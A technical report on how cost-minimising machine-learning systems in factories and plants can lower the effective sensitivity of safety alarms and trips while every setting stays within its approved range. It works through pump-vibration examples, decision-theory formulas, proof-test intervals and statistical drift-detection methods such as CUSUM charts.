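# Assurance of safety thresholds in factories and plants optimised by machine learning

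## Safety thresholds and how they lose sensitivity

Factories and process plants control many hazards with safety thresholds, which are limits that trigger a protective response when a reading crosses them. Examples include the vibration level at which operators stop a machine, the flaw size at which an inspection camera rejects a part, and the remaining wall thickness at which a pipe is repaired. Engineers approve and record each threshold's value. Machine-learning software now sets some thresholds, and in other cases it processes the readings before they are compared with a threshold. If a plant tunes this software for high output and few false alarms, a threshold can become less likely to trigger a response to a real hazard, even while every setting stays within its approved range.

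Suppose a pump feeds hot solvent to a production line. A sensor on the bearing housing measures vibration, and a healthy pump reads about 1.8 mm/s. At 2.9 mm/s operators shut the pump down, which stops the line, and a fitter inspects the bearing. Four times in two months the fitter finds nothing wrong. *How to Set Alarm Levels*, a guide from the industrial-equipment company Baker Hughes, lists loose connectors, faulty sensors, hot surfaces and alarm levels set too low as causes of false alarms like these. The production manager asks for a higher limit. The request is reasonable and may well be harmless, but the plant loses production on the day of a false stop, while a worn bearing that stays under the new limit causes no loss until it fails.

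Bearing damage in a pump can lead to a fire. The blog post *Are your critical alarms set correctly* (2026) describes one at a Texas refinery in March 2023. During a start-up, a pump ran for nearly two hours with too little pressure at its inlet. This caused cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form and collapse in the liquid, and the resulting vibration damaged the bearings. Five days later the shaft seal failed, and about 1,000 pounds of hydrocarbons escaped at 590°F and caught fire. A vibration limit on the pump could have been useful during those five days.

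### The thresholds in a plant and who sets them

Plants usually put more than one limit on the same reading. The pump industry's guide, Hydraulic Institute's *Rotodynamic Pumps for Condition Monitoring* (2016), treats alert, alarm and shutdown limits separately. ISO 20816-3 (ISO, 2022), the vibration standard for industrial machines, has separate clauses on alarm and trip values. An alarm alerts a person, while a trip puts the machine into a safe state, usually by stopping it automatically. The engineering blog Vibrationdata works through an example for a machine much like the solvent pump. It sets the alarm at about 2.9 mm/s by adding the baseline of 1.8 mm/s to a quarter of 4.5 mm/s, the top of the range that the standard treats as acceptable for long-term running (Zone B). The trip is set far higher, between 7.1 and 8.9 mm/s, because it depends on what the machine can survive and not on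 how it normally runs.

Some shutdown limits still rely on operators to act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for September 21, 2019* (2019) records that operators at the Farley plant manually shut down a reactor at full power after the vibration reading on one coolant pump passed the trip criterion in their alarm procedure. A limit on a single pump can therefore stop a reactor, which explains much of the pressure to keep false alarms rare.

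Predictive maintenance schedules repairs by a model's estimate of equipment condition or remaining life instead of at fixed intervals. It affects alarms and repair triggers far more than trips. Baker Hughes describes a common statistical method that collects readings over a learning period and sets the lower alarm at their mean plus three standard deviations. Newer systems combine vibration with operating data such as load. Typical applications of ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025), a standard on predicting machine failure, include setting thresholds and developing strategies to extend component life. In automated inspection, a model often produces the reading itself by giving each part a defect score, and the plant rejects parts that score above a cut-off.

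Safety trips normally operate separately from machine-learning systems. In Automation World's *Aligning Predictive Maintenance with Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hugo Dozois-Caouette of the maintenance-software company MaintainX argues that a shutdown system should keep its own fixed rules and never depend on predictive data. That separation protects the trip from bad data but doesn't limit how often a machine deteriorates far enough to need the trip.

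### A changed setting and a changed sensitivity

The approved figure for the pump, 2.9 mm/s, is the threshold's **nominal value**. Its **effective sensitivity** is the probability that a hazardous condition triggers the response early enough to prevent harm. If 100 such pumps developed dangerous bearing wear and operators stopped 90 of them before a seal leaked, effective sensitivity would be 90%. Of the other ten, any that never set off the alarm are **misses**, and the rest set it off too late. A **false alarm** is a response to a harmless condition, as with the fitter's four healthy bearings.

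**Lead time** is the time between a warning and the failure it warns of. If the pump alarms on Monday and its seal would fail on Saturday, the lead time is five days, which is enough if a spare seal is in the storeroom but not if delivery takes a week. The **operating margin** is the distance between where a process normally runs and its threshold, here 1.1 mm/s. The **permitted band** is the range within which staff may change a setting without fresh approval. A plant could use the cap in ISO 20816-3 to set this band. Under that standard, as summarised by the software vendor Fabrico, the alarm should not normally exceed 1.25 times the Zone B limit, which gives a cap of 5.6 mm/s for the solvent pump. Staff could then nearly double the original alarm value without asking anyone.

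An alarm's nominal value and its effective sensitivity can change independently. Suppose a vibration alarm is set at 2.9 mm/s. If fitters move the sensor to a spot where every reading is a tenth higher, raising the alarm by a tenth, to 3.2 mm/s, keeps its effective sensitivity the same. If the alarm instead stays at 2.9 mm/s but an engineer has the software average the signal over a longer period to suppress noise, short bursts of vibration from a damaged bearing raise the average less, and the alarm detects fewer of them. Even without such a change, an overall vibration limit can miss a localised bearing or gear fault in its early stages, as the monitoring company Acoem's *Setting Better Vibration Alarm Limits By Machine Type* warns. **Sensitivity drift** is a gradual fall in effective sensitivity, whether or not the nominal value changes. An auditor who compares current settings with approved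 ones can miss this drift because the comparison covers only nominal values.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of effective sensitivity. National Law Review's *AI Predictive Maintenance in the Manufacturing and Supply Chains* (2026) cautions manufacturers about vendors who promise "95% accuracy", and separates precision (how often an alert is correct) from recall (how many actual failures the model catches). A high accuracy figure can mislead when the **base rate**, the share of cases in which the hazard is present, is low. If 5 machines in 100 are failing, software that never raises an alert is right 95% of the time. Recall is a much closer measure of effective sensitivity, but it doesn't show whether the warning arrived in time.

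### Protective layers and the maintenance beneath them

Engineers rarely rely on a single threshold. They stack several protections and estimate the remaining risk with a method called layer of protection analysis. The analyst starts with the yearly frequency of an initiating event, the fault that begins the accident. The analyst then multiplies this frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work when needed. The layers have to be independent, so that no single fault disables two of them.

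*LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020) gives a refinery example in which hot liquid could flow backwards out of a reactor and burst a drum. The sequence starts when a false low-level reading stops the feed pumps, which is expected once in ten years. An automatic shut-off valve fails one time in ten, and a pair of relief valves fails one time in a thousand. Multiplying these figures gives one burst in 100,000 years, against a target of no more than one in 10,000. Because the accident starts with a false trip, cutting false trips can make a plant safer as well as more productive. A fair account of lost sensitivity has to weigh that gain against the extra misses.

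Each number in the multiplication depends on maintenance. A table of protection layers from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) allows a relief valve a failure probability of one in a hundred, assuming adequate inspection and maintenance. Bridges and Casarez add that letting the initiating event become more frequent is equivalent to letting a layer fail. Suppose the safety study assumed that the solvent pump would have one seal failure in ten years. If seals begin to fail once a year, the plant has lost as much protection as it would by removing a layer that works nine times in ten.

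Yet the model that schedules the bearing repairs often has no safety status. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), following the main functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, defines a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event. An emergency shutdown meets this definition, and technicians give it periodic proof tests to reveal hidden faults. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes alarm systems as "not normally safety related" but says they reduce the demands on the systems that are. An alarm becomes safety-related once a plant claims that the alarm and its operator together fail less than one time in ten.

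Under the scheme that Bridges and Casarez describe, a plant can let a safeguard run to failure if it is not classified as a protection layer and does not support one. They also report that many companies have no defined maintenance programme for initiating events and protection layers.

ISO/IEC's Usage Level C covers AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. According to a note, the level includes techniques that clearly provide additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping risk acceptable. That description fits a model that adds warnings to a fixed replacement schedule, but it fits poorly once the plant drops the schedule because it has the model. National Law Review describes dropping the schedule as a benefit. In its example, a supplier that replaces the hydraulic seals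 on a press every six months might, with an accurate system, lengthen the interval or end routine replacement. If routine replacement ends, a fault that the model misses will no longer be corrected by a scheduled replacement.

*A Survey on Predictive Maintenance for Industry 4.0* (2020), however, credits predictive maintenance with improving employees' safety by preventing breakdowns, and adds that every maintenance action carries its own risk of harming the machine. Both claims are plausible, but the first holds only if the model catches the faults that the old schedule would have removed. Monitoring can also be part of the safety system. ABB's *Safely monitor the brake status using vibration-based fail-safe monitoring* advertises vibration monitoring built as a safety function up to the second of the four integrity levels in IEC 61508.

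### Six ways to lose sensitivity within the rules

On the solvent pump, effective sensitivity can fall in six ways without anyone breaking a rule.

1. **The limit moves within its band:** an engineer or an optimiser raises the alarm from 2.9 to 4.5 mm/s to end the stoppages.
2. **The model behind a fixed limit changes:** after retraining, a worn bearing that used to score 0.8 against a cut-off of 0.7 scores 0.6.
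3. **The baseline absorbs the wear:** software with a rolling baseline, a picture of normal behaviour that it continually relearns from recent data, comes to treat a deteriorating bearing as normal.
4. **The process runs closer to the limit:** the plant drives the pump harder, and a damaged bearing goes from first alarm to failure in two days instead of five.
5. **The inspection interval grows:** a technician who took readings every month now takes them every quarter, and a fault can begin and end in between.
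6. **The response waits:** the alarm sounds on time, but a planner moves the repair to the next scheduled shutdown.

Several of these are accepted practice when someone controls them. Baker Hughes considers raising an alarm level appropriate in some cases because it lets analysts follow a developing fault, provided that they look for the root cause and restore the old level after the repair. It also accepts switching off an alarm for a limited time. These temporary changes become dangerous when nobody reverses them.

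Relearning can do the same damage without anyone deciding to change the threshold. If the pump's baseline creeps from 1.8 to 3.0 mm/s as the bearing wears, a plant that follows the ISO rule exactly will set the new alarm at 4.1 mm/s. ISO/IEC warns that continual improvement of a model undermines earlier testing, because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers verified. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) concludes that engineers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining.

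Plant owners can put off a shutdown even without software. Baker Hughes recounts that the vibration pioneer Don Bently once diagnosed a cracked shaft in a pump at a nuclear plant. The owner did not want to stop the pump, so Bently told his staff to stay at least 200 miles away.

Three related problems have different causes and need different remedies. Deliberate bypassing takes a protection out of service. Sensor failure corrupts the reading, and better diagnostics or a second sensor can reveal it. A cyberattack involves an adversary, so network security comes first. Plain rule-breaking is also not one of the six, even when it resembles one. The blog post *Are you carrying out vibration analysis* (2025) describes a pump fire that the US Chemical Safety Board reviewed. The company's own programme called for vibration analysis every two months, but the last test had taken place seven months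 before the fire. An auditor could have found that gap in the maintenance log. If the company had first approved a longer interval on a model's advice, the log would have shown no missed test, even though the pump would have been no safer.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical models can show which way a cost-minimising system pushes a threshold, and how slowly sensitivity must fall to escape a statistical alert, but they cannot show how often either happens. Simulations of organisations are used similarly to study production pressure, meaning the incentives and demands that favour output, speed or low cost over protective action. Controlled experiments measure misses directly, because the experimenter knows which faults are present, but they usually rely on simplified conditions. In a seeded-fault test, engineers likewise introduce known faults and record how many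 the system catches, and how early.

Observation and surveys of working plants show what people do with alarms and models, but rarely how many hazards went unnoticed. Accident investigations can reconstruct the whole chain from setting to harm, but only for cases that ended badly, so they are little help in estimating frequency. Standards and laws establish what a plant must do, including management of change, the formal review and approval of a modification before anyone makes it. Whether those duties catch sensitivity drift is a separate empirical question, and the same question applies to the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

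## Theory of why cost-minimising systems move thresholds

Decision theory gives an exact formula for the threshold that minimises the combined cost of false alarms and missed faults. The formula depends only on the readings, the relative cost of the two errors and the base rate of the fault. A change in the recorded relative cost or base rate moves the threshold, whether the change is real or results from poor record-keeping.

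### The cost-minimising alarm rule

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the principle of acting on the prediction with the lowest expected cost, even when another possibility is more likely. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, and a plant may sensibly stop a pump that is probably healthy.

Sounding an alarm has an expected cost equal to the probability that the machine is healthy times the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost equal to the probability that the machine is faulty times the cost of a miss. The alarm should therefore sound when:

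probability faulty × miss cost > probability healthy × false-alarm cost

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) writes the same rule as a cut-off on the probability of a fault. The cut-off equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, the cut-off is 1 in 1,001.

The probability of a fault depends on the base rate and on the reading. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a machine is faulty equal the odds before anyone looked at the reading, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often a faulty machine produces that reading than a healthy one does. Putting the odds into the inequality gives the usual form of the rule, which is to alarm when:

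likelihood ratio > (false-alarm cost / miss cost) × ((1 − base rate) / base rate)

The right-hand side is larger when false alarms cost more, missed faults cost less or faults are rarer. A reading must then be stronger evidence of a fault before the alarm sounds.

The rule assumes that a correct alarm costs nothing, which is rarely true. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a missed failure at $25,000, a false alarm at $500 and a correctly predicted failure at $5,000 for the repair. The paper describes the first two figures as a 50-to-1 ratio. But a missed failure costs only $20,000 more than a predicted one, so the relevant ratio is 40 to 1, and the cheapest policy is to raise an alarm whenever the chance of failure exceeds about 2.4%. Standard software often uses a cut-off of 50%, so minimising cost in this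 case makes the alarm far more sensitive.

### A worked example

Suppose software gives each bearing a fault score. Scores from healthy bearings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores from faulty bearings follow the same curve centred on 3. The alarm limit may be set anywhere from 0.5 to 2.0.

For these two curves the likelihood ratio at a score *x* is e^(3*x* − 4.5). Setting it equal to the right-hand side of the rule, *R*, gives the cheapest limit:

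*x* = 1.5 + ln(*R*) / 3

At first, a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm and 1% of readings come from faulty bearings, so *R* is 0.001 × 99, or 0.099. Then a full order book makes each false alarm five times as expensive, while the cost of a miss stays the same. Finally, the recorded share of readings from faulty bearings falls to 0.2%.

| Situation | *R* | Cheapest limit | Faulty bearings missed | Healthy bearings that set off the alarm |
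|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs, base rate 1% | 0.099 | 0.73 | 1.2% | 23% |
| False stops five times dearer | 0.495 | 1.27 | 4.1% | 10% |
| Recorded base rate also falls to 0.2% | 2.495 | 1.80 | 11.6% | 3.6% |

The share of faulty bearings that the alarm misses rises tenfold across the three limits, all of which lie inside the permitted band. That share is 0.6% at the band's lower end and 15.9% at its upper end.

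Staff would understandably welcome the later limits. Of 10,000 readings under the original conditions, 100 come from faulty bearings. The first limit catches about 99 of them but also produces about 2,300 false alarms, so only one alarm in 24 is correct. A fitter who opens 23 healthy machines for every faulty one will doubt the system, even though this is the cheapest setting according to the formula.

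Under the formula, a change in cost also moves the limit further when the detector is poor. Multiplying *R* by five moves the limit by ln(5)/3, or about 0.54. If the faulty scores centred on 1.5 instead of 3, the same change would move the limit by about 1.07.

### When a higher limit is justified

Whether the full order book justifies raising the limit from 0.73 to 1.27 depends on what a miss costs, because a bearing that fails in service also stops the line. If lost production made up the whole cost of a miss, both costs would rise fivefold, their ratio would not change and the limit should stay at 0.73. If lost production made up 400 of the original 1,000 units, a miss would now cost 2,600 units and the cheapest limit would be 0.95, with 2.0% of faulty bearings missed. A system that updates the cost of false stops but not the cost of misses will raise the limit too far.

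The rest of the miss cost may include injuries, which do not become worse when orders rise. In this case the formula does give a higher limit, because production has become more valuable relative to people's safety. Some plants will reject that result, and they have a reason to, because the tolerable accident frequency in a layer of protection analysis does not depend on how many orders the plant has.

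The cost estimates often leave out injuries. For example, the $25,000 that Dhande and colleagues assign to a missed failure covers emergency downtime and repairs. Suppose that one miss in 1,000 killed someone and that the plant valued preventing a death at $10 million. This would add $10,000 to the expected cost of each miss and lower the cost-minimising cut-off from 2.4% to 1.6%. The theory allows injuries to be included, since Elkan notes that a cost can be something other than money, such as the severity of an illness.

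Research on maintenance often optimises financial cost alone. *Two-stage monitoring design and budgeted condition-based maintenance for LED lighting systems* (2026) simulates crews who replace a light once its predicted risk of failure passes a threshold. Raising this threshold from 0.1% to 13% lowered the combined cost of replacements and downtime by about 7%, from 513 to 478 units. The cost of unnecessary replacements halved, while downtime costs rose from almost nothing to about 8 units. This trade-off is sensible for most lamps, but for a part whose failure can hurt someone, the result depends on whether the downtime cost includes that harm. *Risk or Replace* (2026) also chooses its replacement threshold by minimising cost per unit of time, and suggests explaining the policy to practitioners through an estimate of the safety margin around the failure level. Because the threshold depends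 on costs, a change in prices can change that margin.

A fall in the base rate can justify a higher limit too. Suppose the plant buys better pumps, and only 0.2% of readings, or 20 in 10,000, now come from faulty bearings. A limit of 1.80 misses about 2.3 of those 20, whereas the limit of 1.27 missed about 4.1 per 10,000 readings under the old base rate. Fewer faults get through even though effective sensitivity has fallen. Elkan proves a rule for updating a probability when the base rate changes, provided that faulty and healthy machines each still produce the same readings as before. New pumps that fail more quietly would break this condition.

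The recorded base rate can also fall when the true rate has not. Suppose that fitters replace four out of five worn bearings before they fail, and the database counts only failures. Worn bearings still produce 1% of readings, but the recorded base rate is 0.2%. Software that uses this figure sets the limit at 1.80 and misses 11.6 faults in 10,000 readings, instead of the 2.3 expected from the recorded rate. Even at the plant's own prices, this limit costs about 45% more than a limit of 1.27. The error has the same effect as valuing each miss at a fifth of its true cost. As more bearings fail, the recorded base rate will rise and the limit will come down again. This correction depends on machines failing, which makes it a very bad way to adjust the limit where failures are rare and severe.

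Better detection is the clearest reason for a higher limit. If a new sensor raised the mean score of faulty bearings from 3 to 4, the cheapest limit with the full order book and a true base rate of 1% would be 1.82. This is almost the same limit as in the illusory case, but the alarm would miss only 1.5% of faulty bearings.

Operators who do not want to put a price on injuries can cap the miss rate first and then minimise cost under that cap. With the original sensor, a 5% cap requires a limit no higher than 1.36, so the permitted band should end there rather than at 2.0. But this limit keeps misses within 5% only while the score curves stay as the engineers measured them.

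### Retraining behind a fixed limit

A plant can produce the same loss without moving the limit. Suppose it approves an alarm at a fault probability of 0.5%, the cheapest cut-off when a miss costs as much as 200 false alarms. With a base rate of 1%, a bearing reaches this probability at a score of 1.27. Engineers then retrain the model on recent records in which only 0.2% of readings carry a fault label. By Elkan's update, a bearing that scores 1.27 now gets a probability of 0.1%, and a bearing needs a score of 1.80 to reach 0.5% and set off the alarm. Misses rise from 4.1% to 11.6%.

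A common acceptance test, which checks a measure of ranking quality such as AUC, would not detect the change, because retraining has lowered every probability but kept the bearings in the same order from most to least suspicious. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a cost-based threshold needs calibrated probabilities, not just a correct ranking. Calibrated means that of the machines given a 10% chance of a fault, about 10% have one. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes, a simple and widely used classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

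Retraining on data in which faults are rare can give worse results. Elkan notes that C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, often prunes a tree down to a single answer when nearly all examples belong to one class. A maintenance model pruned this way would classify every machine as healthy.

Costs can also determine which model a plant uses with its alarm limit. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares fault detectors for machines that have no recorded faults of their own. One detector, ADANN, has a lower expected cost than another, DANN, only if a false alarm costs more than about a third as much as a missed faulty reading. This implies that DANN catches more faulty readings and that ADANN's cost advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms. If a missed faulty reading costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, a plant should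 choose DANN. A purchasing team concerned mainly with nuisance stops would choose ADANN, and could do so without changing the alarm limit. A caveat in the paper is that its calculation treats each reading separately, while real maintenance costs depend on when the first alarm comes.

Even when the model is unchanged, a monitor's setting may not give the intended false-alarm rate on new data. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors that interrupt robots when a task seems to be failing. A setting chosen to give 5% false alarms gave about 7% on fresh data for both robot-control models in the main comparison. For one of them, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but interrupting the robot was financially worthwhile only if false alarms stayed below about 1%. These figures give an operator a financial reason to make the monitor much less sensitive or switch it off. The failures here were unfinished tasks,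 so the saving would be harmless. In a plant where the same monitor also protected people, the calculation would leave out the most important cost, which is harm to those people.

### Longer test intervals and smaller margins

Cost-minimising maintenance also affects safety functions that have fixed settings. A shutdown valve may stick without anyone noticing until the next proof test. If such hidden failures occur at a constant rate, the chance that the valve has already failed grows roughly in proportion to the time since the last test, from zero to the failure rate times the test interval. The average is half that maximum:

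average probability of failure on demand = hidden failure rate × test interval / 2

If the valve has one hidden failure per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failing on demand is 0.0044. Testing it every three years raises the average to 0.013. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) reproduces the bands used in the process-industry standard IEC 61511. Safety integrity level 2 covers averages from 0.001 to below 0.01, and level 1 covers 0.01 up to 0.1. The longer interval therefore moves the valve from level 2 to level 1.

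Much of the loss can occur without crossing a boundary. An optimiser that treats 0.01 as a ceiling could extend the interval to almost 20,000 hours, or about 2.3 years. The valve would still qualify for level 2, but its chance of failing when needed would more than double.

Longer intervals can be justified by experience, and SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, published rules in 2008 for deciding when. An interval can at most double and can never exceed 36 months. Before doubling it, engineers must find that the observed failure rate is less than half the rate assumed in the design, and that the whole 90% confidence interval lies below the design rate. In one example, 800 smoke detectors had two hidden failures in two years, against about 11 expected, which was enough to allow doubling. Under these rules, the interval for the valve above could not go from one year to three, however good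 the valve's record.

SINTEF also always compares new evidence with the original design rate. Without this fixed reference, a plant could double a test interval, treat the new value as normal and double it again. The calculation depends on complete and accurate records, so SINTEF tells engineers to check whether staff have recorded and correctly classified every relevant failure. An updated edition, *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), still includes methods for optimising test intervals.

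A process that runs closer to its trip point reaches it more often. Lundteigen and colleagues multiply this demand rate by the probability of failure on demand to get the rate of hazardous events, as in layer of protection analysis. Suppose the highest pressure in a vessel each day follows a bell curve, and the trip point is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The pressure will reach the trip point about once in 12 years. If an optimiser raises throughput until the mean is 3 standard deviations below the trip point, the pressure will reach it about once in two years. With a probability of failure on demand of 0.0044, the expected time between hazardous events drops from about 2,700 years to 460, even though the trip point and the test schedule haven't changed.

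At a margin of 2.5 standard deviations there would be more than two demands a year. IEC 61511 classifies anything above one a year as high-demand operation, and a level 2 function must then tolerate one hardware fault. The simple multiplication also begins to overstate the risk, because each demand reveals any hidden fault, so faults stay hidden for less time. In a case study of a flare system, Lundteigen and colleagues show that raising demands from two to 20 a year lowers the allowed failure probability from 0.005 to 0.0005 and increases proof tests from about four a year to 36.

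### Backlogs and unreliable models

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models how a limited number of human reviewers affects the best threshold. Cases arrive at random, and software gives each one a risk score. A controller then either accepts the automated decision or sends the case to a fixed team of experts. In a factory, the cases would be machine readings and the experts would be the fitters who respond to alarms. Accepting the decision has an expected cost that rises with the risk score and with the unreliability of the software, which switches at random between better and worse states. Sending the case to an expert incurs a fee and lengthens the queue. The model expresses all these costs in money.

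The best policy is to send a case for review when:

expected cost of an automated error ≥ review fee + cost of one more case in the queue

The last term is the shadow price of capacity, the extra long-run cost of one more waiting case. Wang and Rachev prove that this rule is equivalent to a threshold on the risk score for each combination of queue length and software reliability.

They then argue that the threshold never falls as the queue grows, because each new case delays more of the others. The cost-minimising policy therefore accepts automated decisions in a busy week that it would send for review in a quiet one. The proof requires the long-run cost to be convex in queue length, meaning that it rises more steeply as the queue grows, but the argument for this step is loose. It relies partly on an earlier lemma and partly on the claim that the minimum of two convex functions is convex,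 which is not true in general. They also cite older queueing research that reached similar conclusions for systems of constant reliability, so the direction of the effect is probably right.

Worsening software affects the threshold in two opposing ways. Automated errors become more expensive, which favours sending more cases to people and so lowers the threshold. But if the bad spell is likely to last, more cases will need review in future, so the value of a place in the queue (its shadow price) increases, which favours a higher threshold. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold does not rise if the error cost increases at least as much as the shadow price for every possible risk score and queue length. This assumption is hard to check in advance, since the shadow price is part of the solution. It is also very strict. In their simulation, drift adds no error cost at a risk score of zero,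 so the assumption would hold only if the shadow price did not rise at all. The simulated threshold still fell when the software became unreliable, which suggests that the result can hold under weaker conditions.

The simulation models content moderation, not machinery. Ten cases arrive each minute, and five reviewers handle 1.2 each, for a total capacity of 6.0 (the paper states 7.5). A single fixed threshold gave an average cost of 58.37 and a severe-error rate of 40.85%. A policy that responded to the queue but ignored changes in the software's reliability lowered the cost to 27.00 and the error rate to 4.65%. The best policy responded to both, with a cost of 26.05 and an error rate of 2.54%. Compared with the second policy, it cut severe errors by 45% but costs by less than 4%, so a manager comparing only costs would see little reason to track reliability.

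The model assumes that the controller always knows how reliable the software is. In a real plant, planners can count the jobs in their backlog but may have no current measure of how many faults the software misses. They would then raise the threshold when fitters are busy, but would not know to lower it when the software gets worse. The model also assumes that human reviewers never make mistakes, which Wang and Rachev acknowledge as a limitation.

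Their last theorem is that no threshold can solve the problem if the cases that safety rules require people to review arrive faster on average than the team can handle them. Either the queue grows without end or the plant breaks its safety rule. In the bearing example, suppose a plant takes 40 readings a day, 1% of them from faulty bearings, and its fitters can inspect six machines a day. A rule that the alarm may miss no more than 2% of faulty bearings requires a limit of about 0.95, which produces about seven alarms a day. Raising the limit to 1.27 clears the backlog by cutting this to between four and five, but the alarm then misses 4.1% of faulty bearings. To meet the 2% rule without a backlog, the plant would need another fitter or a detector that separates faulty bearings from healthy ones more clearly.

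## Statistical theory of why slow drift escapes alerts

A rise in the miss rate would do little harm if someone noticed it quickly. Plants have software that flags unusual readings, engineers who review failures, managers who follow alarm counts and auditors who check settings. A slow change can escape all of them, mostly for reasons that simple arithmetic can explain.

### Rolling baselines

Suppose the solvent pump's daily vibration readings scatter around 1.8 mm/s with a standard deviation of 0.1. Software compares each reading with the mean of the previous 30 days and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds three standard deviations, or 0.3 mm/s. The bearing then begins to wear, and vibration climbs by 0.015 mm/s a day. The readings in the 30-day window are on average 15.5 days old, so their mean trails the latest reading by 15.5 × 0.015, or about 0.23 mm/s. Without scatter, the difference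 levels off at 0.23 mm/s and the alarm never sounds. After 100 days vibration has risen by 15 standard deviations to 3.3 mm/s. A fixed alarm at 2.9 mm/s would have sounded on day 74.

Real readings scatter, so with the difference at 2.3 standard deviations, about one reading in four would exceed the limit, and a fitter would probably investigate. However, the software may also relearn the standard deviation from the same window, and the climb inflates it. If it does, the alarm would sound on only about one day in a hundred once the wear has lasted a month, and each time it would look like a false alarm.

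Relearning the standard deviation also means that a steeper climb is no easier to detect, except perhaps at the start. A steep rise may trigger an alarm in its first days, while the window still holds mostly healthy readings. After that, doubling the slope doubles both the latest reading's distance from the mean and the relearned standard deviation. A straight-line rise without scatter therefore stays 1.76 standard deviations above the 30-day mean, however steep it is.

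Disease surveillance has the same problem, because a slow outbreak can become part of the baseline. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas for three versions of a widely known method, the Early Aberration Reporting System. C1 compares today's count with those of the previous seven days. If counts rise steadily without scatter, it settles at 1.85 standard deviations, below its limit of 3. C2 leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and today and reaches 2.78, also below the limit of 3. C3 adds up the amounts by which C2 exceeds 1 over three days, so it reaches 5.3 and raises an alarm because its limit is 2.

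*Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a longer gap of ten days, called a guard band. On the solvent pump, a ten-day gap would raise the difference to 3.8 standard deviations if the standard deviation stayed fixed, enough to trigger an alarm. Wear slower than about 0.12 standard deviations a day would still go undetected. The veterinary system also uses each algorithm's detection limit to correct suspected outbreak values before they enter the baseline. Readings from a fault that stays below the limit enter the baseline uncorrected.

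*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) notes that a detector with an outdated baseline gives persistent false alarms after operating conditions change. It recommends suspending anomaly decisions when the software detects such a change, retraining on data from the new normal conditions and then resuming. If the software mistakes bearing wear for a change in operating conditions, this procedure silences the alarm and then trains the model to treat the wear as normal. The paper also suggests scheduling retraining around known changes in process settings. That is safer because an engineer can confirm that somebody changed the pump's speed, whereas bearing wear is not a deliberate change. Pausing updates while alarms are frequent is less reliable because a long anomaly can still enter the baseline, as Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found on industrial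 control data in *Where Does Detection Fail?*.

The drift would show in the baseline itself. After 100 days the pump's 30-day mean is about 3.1 mm/s, up from 1.8 mm/s at commissioning.

### Fixed references and cumulative sums

If the software compared every reading with the original 1.8 mm/s, the same three-standard-deviation limit would trigger on day 21. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is faster still, because it adds up small deviations that would each be unremarkable. The chart for upward shifts uses the formula:

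new sum = max(0, old sum + *y* − *k*)

Here *y* is the reading's distance above the reference in standard deviations, and *k* is an allowance that stops ordinary scatter from accumulating. The chart signals when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. Engineers usually set *k* to half the shift they want to detect quickly. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the chart signals on day 12 of the pump's wear, when vibration has risen by less than 0.2 mm/s.

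The standard measure of such a chart is its average run length, the mean number of readings before it signals. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these values for charts that detect shifts in either direction:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Fixed limit at 3 standard deviations | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every signal is a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
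| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM chart detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the simple limit and gives fewer false alarms. The simple limit is slightly faster for large shifts, so engineers often run both. This comparison explains why Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes CUSUM as mainly a tool for gradual shifts and trends. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in machine-learning controllers, similarly notes that when a machine degrades, each reading looks almost normal at first, and methods that look only for outliers do not detect the change.

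Setting a CUSUM chart to give fewer false alarms can also weaken it, especially against the slowest faults. According to tables in *XCHART Statement*, part of the manual for the statistical software SAS, raising the alarm threshold *h* from 5 to 6 lengthens the average interval between false alarms from 465 readings to 1,277. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes only two more readings on average, but detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 249 readings instead of 139.

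CUSUM also needs an accurate reference. Engineers commonly estimate the healthy mean from a sample and ignore the error in that estimate, according to *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011). With 16 readings, the standard error of the mean is a quarter of a standard deviation. If the reference is too high by that much, a true shift of one standard deviation looks like a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, and detection takes 17 readings instead of 10. A larger sample reduces this error but doesn't correct a reference taken from a bearing that was already worn when the readings began.

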